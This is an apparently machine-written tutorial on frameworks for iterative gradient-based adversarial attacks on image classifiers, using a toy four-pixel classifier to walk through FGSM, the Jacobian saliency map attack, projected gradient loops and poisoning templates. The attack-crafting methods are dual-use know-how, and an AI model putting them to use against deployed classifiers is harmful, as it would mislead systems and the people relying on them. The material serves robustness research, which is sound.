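# Unifying frameworks for iterative gradient-based adversarial attacks

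## What problem does a gradient-based attack solve?

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that a trained machine learning model gives a wrong answer, or a specific answer chosen by the attacker. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In image classification, the main setting for this research, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) stated the search for such images as an optimisation problem: given an image and a label, find the closest image to which the network assigns that label.

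Many attack methods followed. Most of those with access to a model's internals use derivatives to decide which pixels to change, hence the name "gradient-based". *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) described the attacks of its day as one loop of two steps, sensitivity estimation and perturbation selection, so that researchers could compare methods that looked unrelated. Later papers have divided the field in other ways. All of these frameworks start from the same problem, which has two versions.

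### A classifier and its input gradient

A toy classifier, invented here because it is small enough to work through by hand, shows what the problem involves. It takes images of four grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and sorts them into three classes, the digits 1, 4 and 7. For each class it multiplies the pixels by a row of weights and adds up the products. The sum is the class's logit, its raw score. The image x = (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) gives these values:

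| Class | Weights on the four pixels | Logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, −1, 0 | 2 | 0.665 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.245 |
| 7 | 1, −1, −1, 2 | 0 | 0.090 |

A deep network computes its logits through many layers instead of one, but then treats them the same way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes Z(x) for the list of logits and F(x) = softmax(Z(x)) for the output. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If class 1 has logit 2 and the other two classes have logits 1 and 0, the output for class 1 is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. The predicted label C(x) is the class with the largest output, here class 1.

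An attack also needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model's output fits a label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −ln F(x)_y, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to label y. For the toy image, the loss is 0.41 for label 1, 1.41 for label 4 and 2.41 for label 7. Attacks use the loss instead of the predicted label because the predicted label stays constant as a pixel changes and then jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to follow.

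Backpropagation computes the derivatives of the loss by the chain rule, working from the output back through the layers. Training keeps the images fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the weights to adjust the weights. An attack instead keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation back to the pixels, which gives the input gradient, g = ∇ₓL(x, y). In the toy case, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, with 1 subtracted for class y. These derivatives are −0.3348, 0.2447 and 0.0900. Multiplying them by the fourth pixel's weights and adding the products gives the derivative for that pixel, 0 × (−0.3348) + 3 × 0.2447 + 2 × 0.0900 = 0.91. The whole input gradient is (−0.58, −0.42, 0.73, 0.91), so darkening the first two pixels and brightening the last two would raise the loss for label 1.

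This calculation requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights and architecture has full, or "white-box", access. An attacker with query, or "black-box", access can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be all the probabilities or just the winning label, and the number of queries may be limited. Assuming full access can be realistic even when the attacker can only query the model. Carlini and Wagner point to earlier work in which attackers trained a surrogate model by querying the original, then transferred adversarial examples from the surrogate to the original. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to assume that the attacker knows everything about a defence except small replaceable secrets, such as fresh random numbers, because robustness against full access implies robustness against query access,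 but not the reverse.

### Measuring the change

The perturbation δ is the changed image minus the original. Its size depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of changes into one number. Suppose an attacker darkens the first pixel of the toy image by 0.3 and brightens the third by 0.4. Then δ = (−0.3, 0, 0.4, 0).

| Norm | Rule | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of components that change | 2 |
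| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| l2 | square root of the sum of squares (Euclidean length) | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| l∞ | largest absolute change | 0.4 |

The last three belong to one family, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with l∞ as the limit for large p. The l0 count is not strictly a norm, but researchers treat it as one. Each pixel in a colour image has three channels, so the l0 count also needs a convention. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its channels changes.

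The budget ε is the largest perturbation size that the attacker may use, and it must be read together with the norm that measures it. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 components. An l∞ budget of 3/255 lets each component change by up to three brightness levels out of 255, which allows an l2 length of up to √150,528 × 3/255, or about 4.6. A small norm does not guarantee that two images look alike. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure perfectly matches human perception, and Carlini and colleagues describe norm budgets as a highly limited model of real threats. They still defend using them, because a model that fails under such tight limits will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones.

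The changed image must also still be a valid image, so every component has to stay between 0 and 1. This box constraint is written x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ, where d is the number of components. In the toy example, the first pixel is already at 1 and cannot get brighter, and the fourth is at 0 and cannot get darker. A common way to enforce the constraint is clamping, which resets any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0. The attacks in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) use clamping.

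### The two optimisation problems

An attacker wants to change the loss a lot while keeping the perturbation small, and these aims conflict. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) formulate the attack as a single problem with both objectives, then classify existing methods by how they resolve the conflict. A fixed-budget attack limits the perturbation's size and optimises the loss. A minimum-norm attack requires the label to change and minimises the perturbation's size. Either kind can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where only a chosen label t does.

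| | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε | minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, with C(x + δ) ≠ y |
| Targeted | minimise L(x + δ, t) over δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε | minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, with C(x + δ) = t |

Here y is the correct label, and the box constraint applies in all four cells. In the fixed-budget column, the untargeted attacker increases the loss on the correct label, while the targeted attacker decreases the loss on the chosen label t. Minimising L(x + δ, t) is the same as maximising −L(x + δ, t), so *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) treats the targeted attack as the untargeted problem with a different loss. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) shows that the same change of sign works without gradients, for attackers who have only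 query access. In the minimum-norm column, only the condition on the label changes.

The toy classifier is simple enough to solve. The logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 4 equals 2x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ − 3x₄, which is 1 for the original image. If each pixel can move by at most ε, this gap can shrink by at most (2 + 1 + 3 + 3)ε = 9ε. The label can therefore change to 4 once ε exceeds 1/9, about 0.111, which is the minimum l∞ perturbation for target 4. With a fixed budget of 0.12, the changed image (0.88, 0.38, 0.62, 0.12) has logits 1.52, 1.60 and 0.12. The loss for label 1 rises from 0.41 to 0.85, the loss for label 4 falls from 1.41 to 0.77, and the classifier outputs 4.

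Target 7 requires a much larger l∞ perturbation, at least 3/7 (about 0.43), because class 7 must overtake class 4 as well as class 1. The choice of target can thus determine how robust a model looks, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest target, the hardest target, and one drawn at random. An untargeted minimum-norm attack corresponds to the easiest target, which here requires a perturbation of 0.111. The appropriate goal depends on the application. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless and has little use for the opposite mistake.

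### Why a deep network has no closed solution

The calculation above worked because each logit was a linear function of the pixels. Deep networks have nonlinear units between their layers, most often ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Within one pattern the logits are linear again, and linear programming can quickly check whether some permitted input changes the label, but it is hard to know which pattern to check.

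Both problems are therefore non-convex, so a point that is better than all its neighbours may still be far from the best point overall. Papernot and colleagues gave non-convexity as the reason the minimum-norm problem seldom has a closed-form solution, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives the same reason for the fixed-budget problem.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that finding the worst perturbation in a box around the input is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that the smallest l1 perturbation is hard to find even approximately. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of about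 ln n of the minimum for a network with n neurons. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, cites a proof by Soltanalian that exact verification stays hard even after random noise has shifted every weight.

These results concern the worst-case network, and the problem may be easier on trained networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The searches ended at local maxima that were far apart but had nearly equal losses. Mądry and colleagues concluded that gradient methods handle the fixed-budget problem well in practice, but acknowledged that there could be isolated, higher maxima that these methods rarely find.

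Gradient methods replace the loss near the current image with its linear approximation, L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and g·δ is the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient component. One backward pass computes all of g, however many pixels there are, and maximising a linear function under a norm constraint is easy. In a ReLU network, the logits are linear in the input until some unit switches on or off, so the approximation is a natural one.

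Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the attacks' success to linearity. If a linear score has n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, an l∞ perturbation of size ε can shift the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and an ε of 1/255, which is one brightness level, the shift is 5.9, more than enough to reorder logits like those in the toy example. They demonstrated the effect on a logistic regression, a linear two-class model, trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

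The approximation gets worse with distance. For the toy image, it predicts a loss of 0.73 at ε = 0.12 and 1.47 at ε = 0.4, while the true values are 0.85 and 2.74. The error grows this much even though the only curvature in this classifier comes from the softmax and the logarithm. It is harmless here because the direction is still right. In a deep network, the direction can change too. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. Iterative attacks therefore recompute the gradient after each short step.

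### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

Researchers mostly run these attacks on their own models to search for worst-case behavior, which random testing is poor at finding. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails on one input in a billion, so a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

Once an attack has made the toy classifier mislabel an image at distance 0.12, the smallest adversarial perturbation for that image cannot exceed 0.12, whatever method found it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) states the general form, that every distance a minimum-norm attack returns is an upper bound on the true minimum. A failed attack does not establish a corresponding lower bound. If an attacker got the sign wrong and moved every toy pixel as far as the box allows in the direction that favours class 1, the classifier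 would still return the label 1 at ε = 0.4, more than three times the budget that suffices.

Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, is the best-known case of such an error. Papernot and colleagues proposed it in 2015 and reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier from 95.89% to 0.45%. A year later, Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples on distilled networks for every image they tried, which showed that distillation had defeated the older attack without removing the adversarial examples.

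Smaller overestimates of robustness are harder to spot. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with projected gradient descent, a standard iterative gradient attack, on a model trained with adversarial examples. The model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classified correctly under attack, was more than 22 percentage points lower with the new attack. Seven years later, Scionis and colleagues still object that a high robust accuracy in a standard evaluation may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the number alone is not enough to tell which.

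Only a proof can give a lower bound on robustness. A verifier computes a lower bound on the gap between the correct logit and each rival, over all perturbations within the budget. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that if this bound is positive for every rival, no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. Fast verifiers compute the bound by replacing the set of reachable states inside the network with a larger, simpler set, which makes the bound less precise. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) notes that every method of this kind must become loose once the l2 budget is large enough.

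In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace part of the looseness to geometry. The corners of a box that encloses a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is twice as far for four pixels and 388 times as far for 150,528 components. By keeping a tighter shape, they raised the share of inputs with a proof of correct classification by 17% to 57.5% on five small image classifiers, which suggests how much robustness the earlier proofs had missed. Even a tight proof covers only the inputs on which someone ran the verifier and, as Carlini and colleagues point out, gives no guarantee for the next image the model receives.

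## What are the two steps that the attacks repeat?

The fast gradient sign method, from 2014, changes every pixel slightly, while the Jacobian saliency map attack, from 2015, turns only a few pixels fully white. In their paper on defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues described both attacks as the same two steps, repeated if necessary until the model outputs the label that the attacker wants.

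### The crafting loop

The attacker starts with an image x, a target label t, and the weights of the model or of a surrogate. Sensitivity estimation (in full, "direction sensitivity estimation") measures how much a small change in each input component would push the model towards a different class. Perturbation selection turns those measurements into a change of the image. If the model then outputs t, the attack is over. If not, both steps start again from the changed image. As pseudocode, with x' for the current image and u for the latest change:

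```
x' = x
while C(x') ≠ t:
    s  = sensitivity of the model at x' to each component
    u  = a change selected on the basis of s
    x' = x' + u
return x'
```

The loop approximates a solution to this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to F(x + δ) = Y*

δ is the sum of all the changes u, and Y* is a list with a 1 for the target class and a 0 for every other class. The constraint, taken literally, requires a probability of exactly 1, which a softmax never outputs, so the loop checks only whether the target class has the highest probability. With the constraint read that way, the problem is the targeted minimum-norm problem. But no line of the loop minimises ‖δ‖, so the perturbation stays small only if the attacker selects small changes and stops at the first success.

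The framework does not specify a measure of sensitivity or a norm. Besides the measures in the two attacks, Papernot and colleagues mention one by Miyato and colleagues that approximates second derivatives. Miyato and colleagues used it to train models, however, and reported no attacks with it.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues estimate sensitivity with the input gradient and then add

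δ = ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function replaces every positive number with 1 and every negative number with −1, so each component with a nonzero derivative moves by exactly ε. The formula maximises the linear approximation of the loss within an l∞ budget. For the toy image, the input gradient (−0.58, −0.42, 0.73, 0.91) has the signs (−1, −1, 1, 1). With ε = 0.12, a single backward pass produces the changed image from the earlier example, which the toy classifier labels 4.

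The method needed little computation and worked well on the networks of 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.25, the network misclassified 89.4% of the changed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a similar network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

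A larger ε does not always make an attack much more effective. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which the error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε ranged from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255.

One plausible reason is that the linear approximation gets worse with distance. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by dividing the straight line from an image to its adversarial example into the segments on which the network is exactly linear. The two images lay in different linear regions, and the line had more segments than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. The sign method can still work, however, as long as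 most derivatives keep their signs.

The original method needs two adjustments to fit the loop, because it is untargeted and stops after one pass. To aim at a label t, the attacker computes the gradient of L(x, t) and subtracts the sign step instead of adding it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with both the targeted and the iterative versions.

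The toy classifier shows why an attacker might need to iterate. For target 7, the gradient of the loss is (0.42, 1.58, 0.73, −1.09), so the targeted sign step darkens the first three pixels by ε and brightens the fourth by ε. No value of ε makes this single step succeed. When ε is below 0.5, class 4 has a higher logit than class 7, and at 0.5 they tie. Above 0.5, the second and third pixels are already black, and brightening the fourth helps class 4 more than class 7.

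Yet an l∞ budget just above 3/7 is enough to reach label 7. The successful perturbation darkens the first pixel by only about 0.29 and moves the others by about 0.43. A single sign step cannot produce it, because such a step cannot move pixels by different amounts. Shorter steps can, because the derivative for the first pixel changes sign once class 4 overtakes class 1, and the attack then stops darkening that pixel.

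### The Jacobian saliency map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, differentiated the model's outputs instead of its loss. The result is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each class and one column for each input component. The entry ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output for class j changes as component i increases. The input gradient combines these rates across all classes into one number per component.

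Perturbation selection then gives every component a score, its saliency for the target t:

S(x, t)[i] = 0, if ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0

S(x, t)[i] = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, otherwise

The first condition excludes pixels that would lower the target's output if they got brighter. The second excludes pixels that would raise the combined output of the other classes. Each remaining pixel's score is the product of the sizes of these two effects, so it is high only if brightening the pixel both raises the target's output and lowers the combined output of the others. Reversing both inequalities gives a version that finds pixels to darken.

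An invented Jacobian for three pixels and three classes shows how the selection works. The target is class 4.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | −1 | −4 | 2 |
| Class 4 (target) | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Class 7 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of classes 1 and 7 | −3 | −6 | 1 |
| Saliency | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel 2 fails the first condition because brightening it lowers the target's output by 1 per unit. Pixel 3 has the largest effect on the target, but it fails the second because brightening it also raises the other classes' outputs by a total of 1, so only pixel 1 remains.

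Papernot and colleagues found this rule too strict in practice because very few single pixels pass both tests, so they scored pixels in pairs. The attacker adds the two pixels' values in each column and applies the same conditions to the sums. One pixel can then make up for another that narrowly fails a condition. In the example, pixels 1 and 2 score 1 × 9 = 9, pixels 1 and 3 score 7 × 2 = 14, and pixels 2 and 3 score 4 × 5 = 20. The attack therefore brightens pixels 2 and 3, although neither qualified alone.

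The score is a heuristic, so the highest-scoring pair is not always the best. Per unit of brightening, pixels 2 and 3 increase the target's lead over class 1 by 6 and its lead over class 7 by 7. Pixels 1 and 3 score lower, even though they increase the same leads by 6 and 10. The formula uses the sum over all rivals, while the label depends on the strongest one.

The formula is written for the model's outputs, but Papernot and colleagues got better results by differentiating the logits, the layer just before the softmax. They explained that the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which give a poor picture of how the network responds. Using probabilities would also make the second condition redundant, because probabilities add up to 1 and the other classes together lose exactly what the target gains. The score would then be the square of the target's derivative. Logits have no fixed total,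 so the two conditions measure different things.

After choosing a pair of pixels, the attack adds a fixed amount θ to both, computes a new Jacobian and selects another pair. Papernot and colleagues set θ = 1, which turns both pixels fully white, and then removed them from the search. The attack stops when the model outputs the target class, when no pixels are left, or when it reaches a cap on the number of changed pixels. Their cap was 14.5% of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, which allows 56 passes and 112 changed pixels.

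In 2015 they ran the attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network for digits, with 30,000 MNIST images and all nine wrong labels for each image. It reached the target in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. Darkening pixels had a lower success rate, 64.7%. In the distillation paper, Papernot and colleagues used the attack on a CIFAR-10 network, where it reached between 88% and 93% of the targets, depending on the experiment, and changed at most 112 of 3,072 components. These networks had no defence and were small even for their time, so the rates are weak evidence of how the attack would do on a current model.

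White dots on an image are visible, so Papernot and colleagues also tested whether people could still recognize the digits. Participants recruited online correctly identified the digit in 95.3% of the unaltered images and in about 90% of those with less than 14.29% of the pixels changed. Above that level, the rate fell to 71%.

The digit 1 was among the hardest target labels to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Papernot and colleagues used the first Jacobian, computed before the attack changes any pixels, to count the pixel pairs with a saliency above zero. They found that, averaged over source and target digits, fewer such pairs meant a harder target.

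### The two attacks side by side

| | Fast gradient sign method | Jacobian saliency map attack |
|---|---|---|
| Function to differentiate | loss for one label | logit of every class |
| Sensitivity estimate | one number per component | one number per component and class |
| Components changed per pass | all | two |
| Size of each change | ε, chosen in advance | θ, chosen in advance |
| Work per pass | one backward pass | full Jacobian, then a score for every pair |
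| Number of passes | one in the original version | up to 56 on MNIST |
| Resulting perturbation | faint and everywhere | strong and in few places |

The difference in computation grows with the size of the image. Backpropagation yields one row of the Jacobian per backward pass, so a model with ten classes needs ten passes. The attack must then score up to 306,936 pairs for an MNIST image. That was manageable in 2015, when each adversarial example took Papernot and colleagues less than a second. The number of pairs grows with the square of the input size, although they saw no reason why the attack should do worse on larger networks. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 11.3 billion pairs.

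In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) recommended the sign method for producing many adversarial examples quickly, although its perturbations are relatively large and may be easier to detect. In their view, the saliency attack produces smaller perturbations but requires more computation.

The type of input also matters. In the distillation paper, Papernot and colleagues advised choosing an attack based on which perturbations are acceptable in the application. A photograph can tolerate a faint change to every pixel, but a spam email or a malicious program cannot tolerate a small change to every feature, so an attack that alters only a few features is more useful there.

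They incorrectly wrote that the sign step effectively minimises the Euclidean distance between the two images. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it for the l∞ distance. On the toy image, a sign step must have a Euclidean length of 0.222 to reach a tie with class 4, but a different perturbation does so at 0.209.

### What the framework adds and what it lacks

Each attack had been presented as a whole, but the framework separates the choice of what to differentiate from the choice of how to turn the derivatives into a change, so an attacker can vary one and keep the other. The variants in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* are made this way. The "Fast Gradient L2" method uses the same gradient as the sign method but divides it by its Euclidean length instead of taking signs, so more sensitive pixels change more. For the toy image, the perturbation of length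 0.24 is (−0.10, −0.07, 0.13, 0.16), which also produces the label 4.

Researchers can also combine parts of the two original attacks. In the black-box paper, Papernot and colleagues needed new images to train a surrogate, so they used the sensitivity estimate of the saliency attack with the selection rule of the sign method. They took the Jacobian row for the label that the attacked model had assigned to an image, and moved every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of its entry in that row.

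The separation also helps to locate discrepancies between descriptions of an attack. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, prints the formula of the fast gradient sign method without the sign function. This formula differs from the usual one only in perturbation selection. Without the sign function, the fourth toy pixel would change about twice as much as the second, and the total change would depend on how steep the loss is.

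Defenders can aim at a single step too, and defensive distillation was an attempt to disrupt sensitivity estimation by making the gradients smaller.

The framework does not supply a rule for choosing the step size. Both attacks take it as a fixed parameter. In the toy example, a single sign step with ε = 0.11 fails to reach label 4, and one with ε = 0.12 succeeds but is larger than necessary. For the saliency attack, Papernot and colleagues chose θ = 1 by trial, after smaller values increased the number of pixels the attack changed.

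The loop also has no line that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so a failed attack can appear to succeed. On the toy image, the single sign step towards label 7 cannot succeed within this range. With ε = 0.6 and no limit on pixel values, the step produces (0.4, −0.1, −0.1, 0.6), which the classifier labels 7, but the negative values are not valid pixels. Clamping them to 0 changes the output to 4. Implementers have had to add the missing line themselves. CleverHans offers clipping as an option, and the saliency attack stops considering pixels that have reached 0 or 1.

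The loop is also not guaranteed to end. If every sensitivity is zero, or if the changes cancel each other out, it runs forever. The cap in the saliency attack prevents this, but the search can still miss an adversarial example. The attack takes the pair that looks best at each pass and never reverses a choice, so a poor early pair stays in the image. About 7,800 of the 270,000 attempts on MNIST failed, and the procedure cannot show whether those images had no adversarial example within 112 pixels or the search missed one.

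Finally, the framework describes how attacks differ but provides no measure for ranking them. To compare the two attacks in the black-box paper, Papernot and colleagues had to add their own criterion, equal l1 norm. A sign step that moves every pixel by 0.4 has the same l1 norm as a saliency perturbation that moves 40% of the pixels by 1. They built adversarial examples on several surrogates and counted how many the attacked model misclassified. Neither attack was consistently better, and they concluded that the choice should depend on whether the attacker prefers to change all features a little or a few features a lot.

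Under their measure, the saliency attack could change 40% of the pixels, which is ten times what it needed with full access to the model and far above the level at which people began to misread the digits. When the attack changed only 7.14% of the pixels, an average of 14.70% of the examples fooled the attacked model. The two perturbations would also be unequal under a different norm. The sign step is smaller in l∞ (0.4 against 1), while the saliency perturbation is smaller in l0 (about 314 pixels against 784).

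## How do later frameworks divide the same loop?

The crafting loop of Papernot and colleagues has no rule for the step size, no operation that keeps pixel values valid and no guarantee of terminating. Later frameworks add these, and some extend the loop to other problems, such as attacks on training data. The frameworks also divide the loop differently, so the same operation can belong to different steps in different frameworks.

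### An objective and a set of permitted inputs

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe an attack by an objective A, a number that rises as the attack becomes more effective, and a set Φ(x) of the versions of the input x that the attacker may produce. The problem is then

maximise A(x', y, κ) over x' in Φ(x)

where κ stands for what the attacker knows about the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the weights. An attacker who lacks the weights uses those of a surrogate. One loop searches for the solution:

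```
x' = x
repeat:
    old = x'
    x'  = projection onto Φ(x) of (old + η × gradient of A at old)
until A(x') and A(old) differ by at most t
return x'
```

The projection moves any point outside Φ(x) to the nearest point inside. For an image, Φ(x) usually combines a norm budget with limits on pixel values. An attacker who must leave part of the image unchanged can set the lower and upper limits for those pixels to their original values.

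A line search sets the step length η by looking for the most effective length along the gradient in at most 20 trials. The stopping rule is also new, in that the loop continues after the label has changed and ends when the objective stops improving, typically after about a hundred passes. Demontis and colleagues use this rule because they want the model to be confidently wrong, since such examples transfer better to other models. The template therefore excludes minimum-norm attacks, which they describe as a substantially different problem.

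The template covers poisoning attacks, in which the attacker changes training examples instead of the input to a finished model. The objective measures the harm to the model after training, and the same loop moves a training example in the direction that increases this harm. The gradient is much harder to compute because moving the example changes the trained weights, so the attacker has to differentiate those weights with respect to the example. Demontis and colleagues did this for logistic regression and obtained a new attack.

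### Interchangeable parts

In 2019, Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, in *The Attack Generator*, proposed that researchers publish parts of attacks instead of whole ones. They divide an attack into an optimisation problem and a method for solving it. The problem combines three measures: specificity (which output the attacker wants), imperceptibility (how noticeable the perturbation is) and scope (on which inputs the same perturbation has to work). One example is

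minimise (1/N) Σᵢ l(F(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) + γ‖δ‖ₚ

where yᵢ is the output that the attacker wants for image xᵢ. The loss l measures specificity, the average over N images measures scope, and the norm, with weight γ, measures imperceptibility. With N = 1, this is an ordinary attack on one image. Assion and colleagues list four kinds of specificity, three scopes, four kinds of imperceptibility and three kinds of solution method, which makes 144 combinations, although some options overlap.

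Assion and colleagues tested the idea by modifying an existing attack on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image. The original attack could make pedestrians disappear from the model's output for a street scene. Changing the specificity measure gave an attack that makes the pedestrians larger, and changing the imperceptibility measure gave one that shifts pixels instead of recolouring them. In the pixel-shifting attack, δ contains a displacement for each pixel, and the penalty is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring displacements, which favours smooth distortions. The paper shows sample images from one network but no success rates, so the experiment is evidence that the parts can be combined, but not that the new attacks are strong.

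Attack software has a similar structure. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) separates each gradient-based attack in its library into a prediction function, a loss function and a perturbation routine. The routine doesn't depend on the details of the other two parts, so a user can replace them without changing it. Usually, the prediction function returns logits and the loss is cross-entropy. In the library's feature attack, the prediction function returns the activity of an internal layer, and the loss is the squared difference between that activity and the activity another image produces in the same layer. The same routine then perturbs the first image so that the network represents it like the second.

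Ding and colleagues list the Jacobian saliency map attack under "other attacks", although it uses derivatives and was one of the two attacks the original framework described. They don't explain why, but it is probably because their design assumes a single loss, while the saliency attack needs the derivatives of every class.

### The generalised algorithm

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, wrote a general algorithm in order to trace failed attacks to particular lines. In simplified notation, it reads:

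```
1  x0 = starting point chosen from x
2  m  = the model, or a surrogate for it
3  δ  = 0
4  repeat n times:
5      δ' = δ − α × gradient of L(x0 + δ, y) computed on m
6      δ  = δ' after applying the constraints
7  return the best δ found in any pass
```

L is a loss that the attacker minimises, so an untargeted attack uses the negative of the cross-entropy.

In line 1, the attacker usually starts from the original image, but can also start from a randomly perturbed copy or an image that already belongs to the target class. With a random start, an implementer should still measure the budget from the original image, because measuring it from the starting point x0 could allow a total change of up to 2ε. In line 2, the attacker chooses a surrogate if the model is not differentiable or not smooth enough. The attack then succeeds only if its result also fools the real model.

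Line 5 is the gradient step, with learning rate α. Line 6 keeps the result within the permitted region. For a fixed l∞ budget, it clips each component of δ to [−ε, ε] and keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. A minimum-norm attack can change the constraints from pass to pass. Line 7 selects the best perturbation from all passes, because the last one may be worse than an earlier one.

An untargeted attack on the toy classifier illustrates the lines. It starts from the original image, with ε = 0.12 and α = 0.1.

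| Pass | δ' after line 5 | δ after line 6 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.06, −0.04, 0.07, 0.09) | unchanged | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.14, −0.10, 0.19, 0.22) | (−0.12, −0.10, 0.12, 0.12) | 4 |
| 3 | (−0.22, −0.17, 0.26, 0.27) | (−0.12, −0.12, 0.12, 0.12) | 4 |

The crafting loop would have stopped after the second pass. This algorithm continues, and the third pass increases the loss for label 1 from 0.83 to 0.85. Line 5 contains no sign function, but the result equals a single sign step of size 0.12 because the repeated steps pushed every pixel to the limit set by the constraint.

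Taken literally, though, line 5 does not cover the fast gradient sign method, which ignores the size of the derivatives. The algorithm has separate lines for the start, the surrogate and the constraints, but it reduces perturbation selection to multiplication by α.

### Six categories

The first version of AttackBench restores that choice. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks by six properties:

| Category | Examples |
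|---|---|
| Problem type | fixed budget, minimum norm |
| Loss | cross-entropy, difference of logits (a margin loss) |
| Starting point | original image, random point |
| Gradient processing | signs, division by the gradient's length, largest components only |
| Optimiser | plain gradient descent, momentum, Adam, second-order methods |
| Step schedule | constant, linear or cosine decay, reduction when the loss stops improving |

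Gradient processing and the optimiser together cover what Papernot and colleagues called perturbation selection. Gradient processing uses only the current gradient, while an optimiser can also use earlier ones. Momentum, for example, adds a share of the previous steps to the new one. The optimiser category also includes the projection, but a surrogate has no category of its own.

The appendix of a later version lists the attacks only by problem type, norm and the software libraries that contain them. That list is enough for a benchmark that runs each attack as a finished program, but it no longer shows how attacks of the same type differ.

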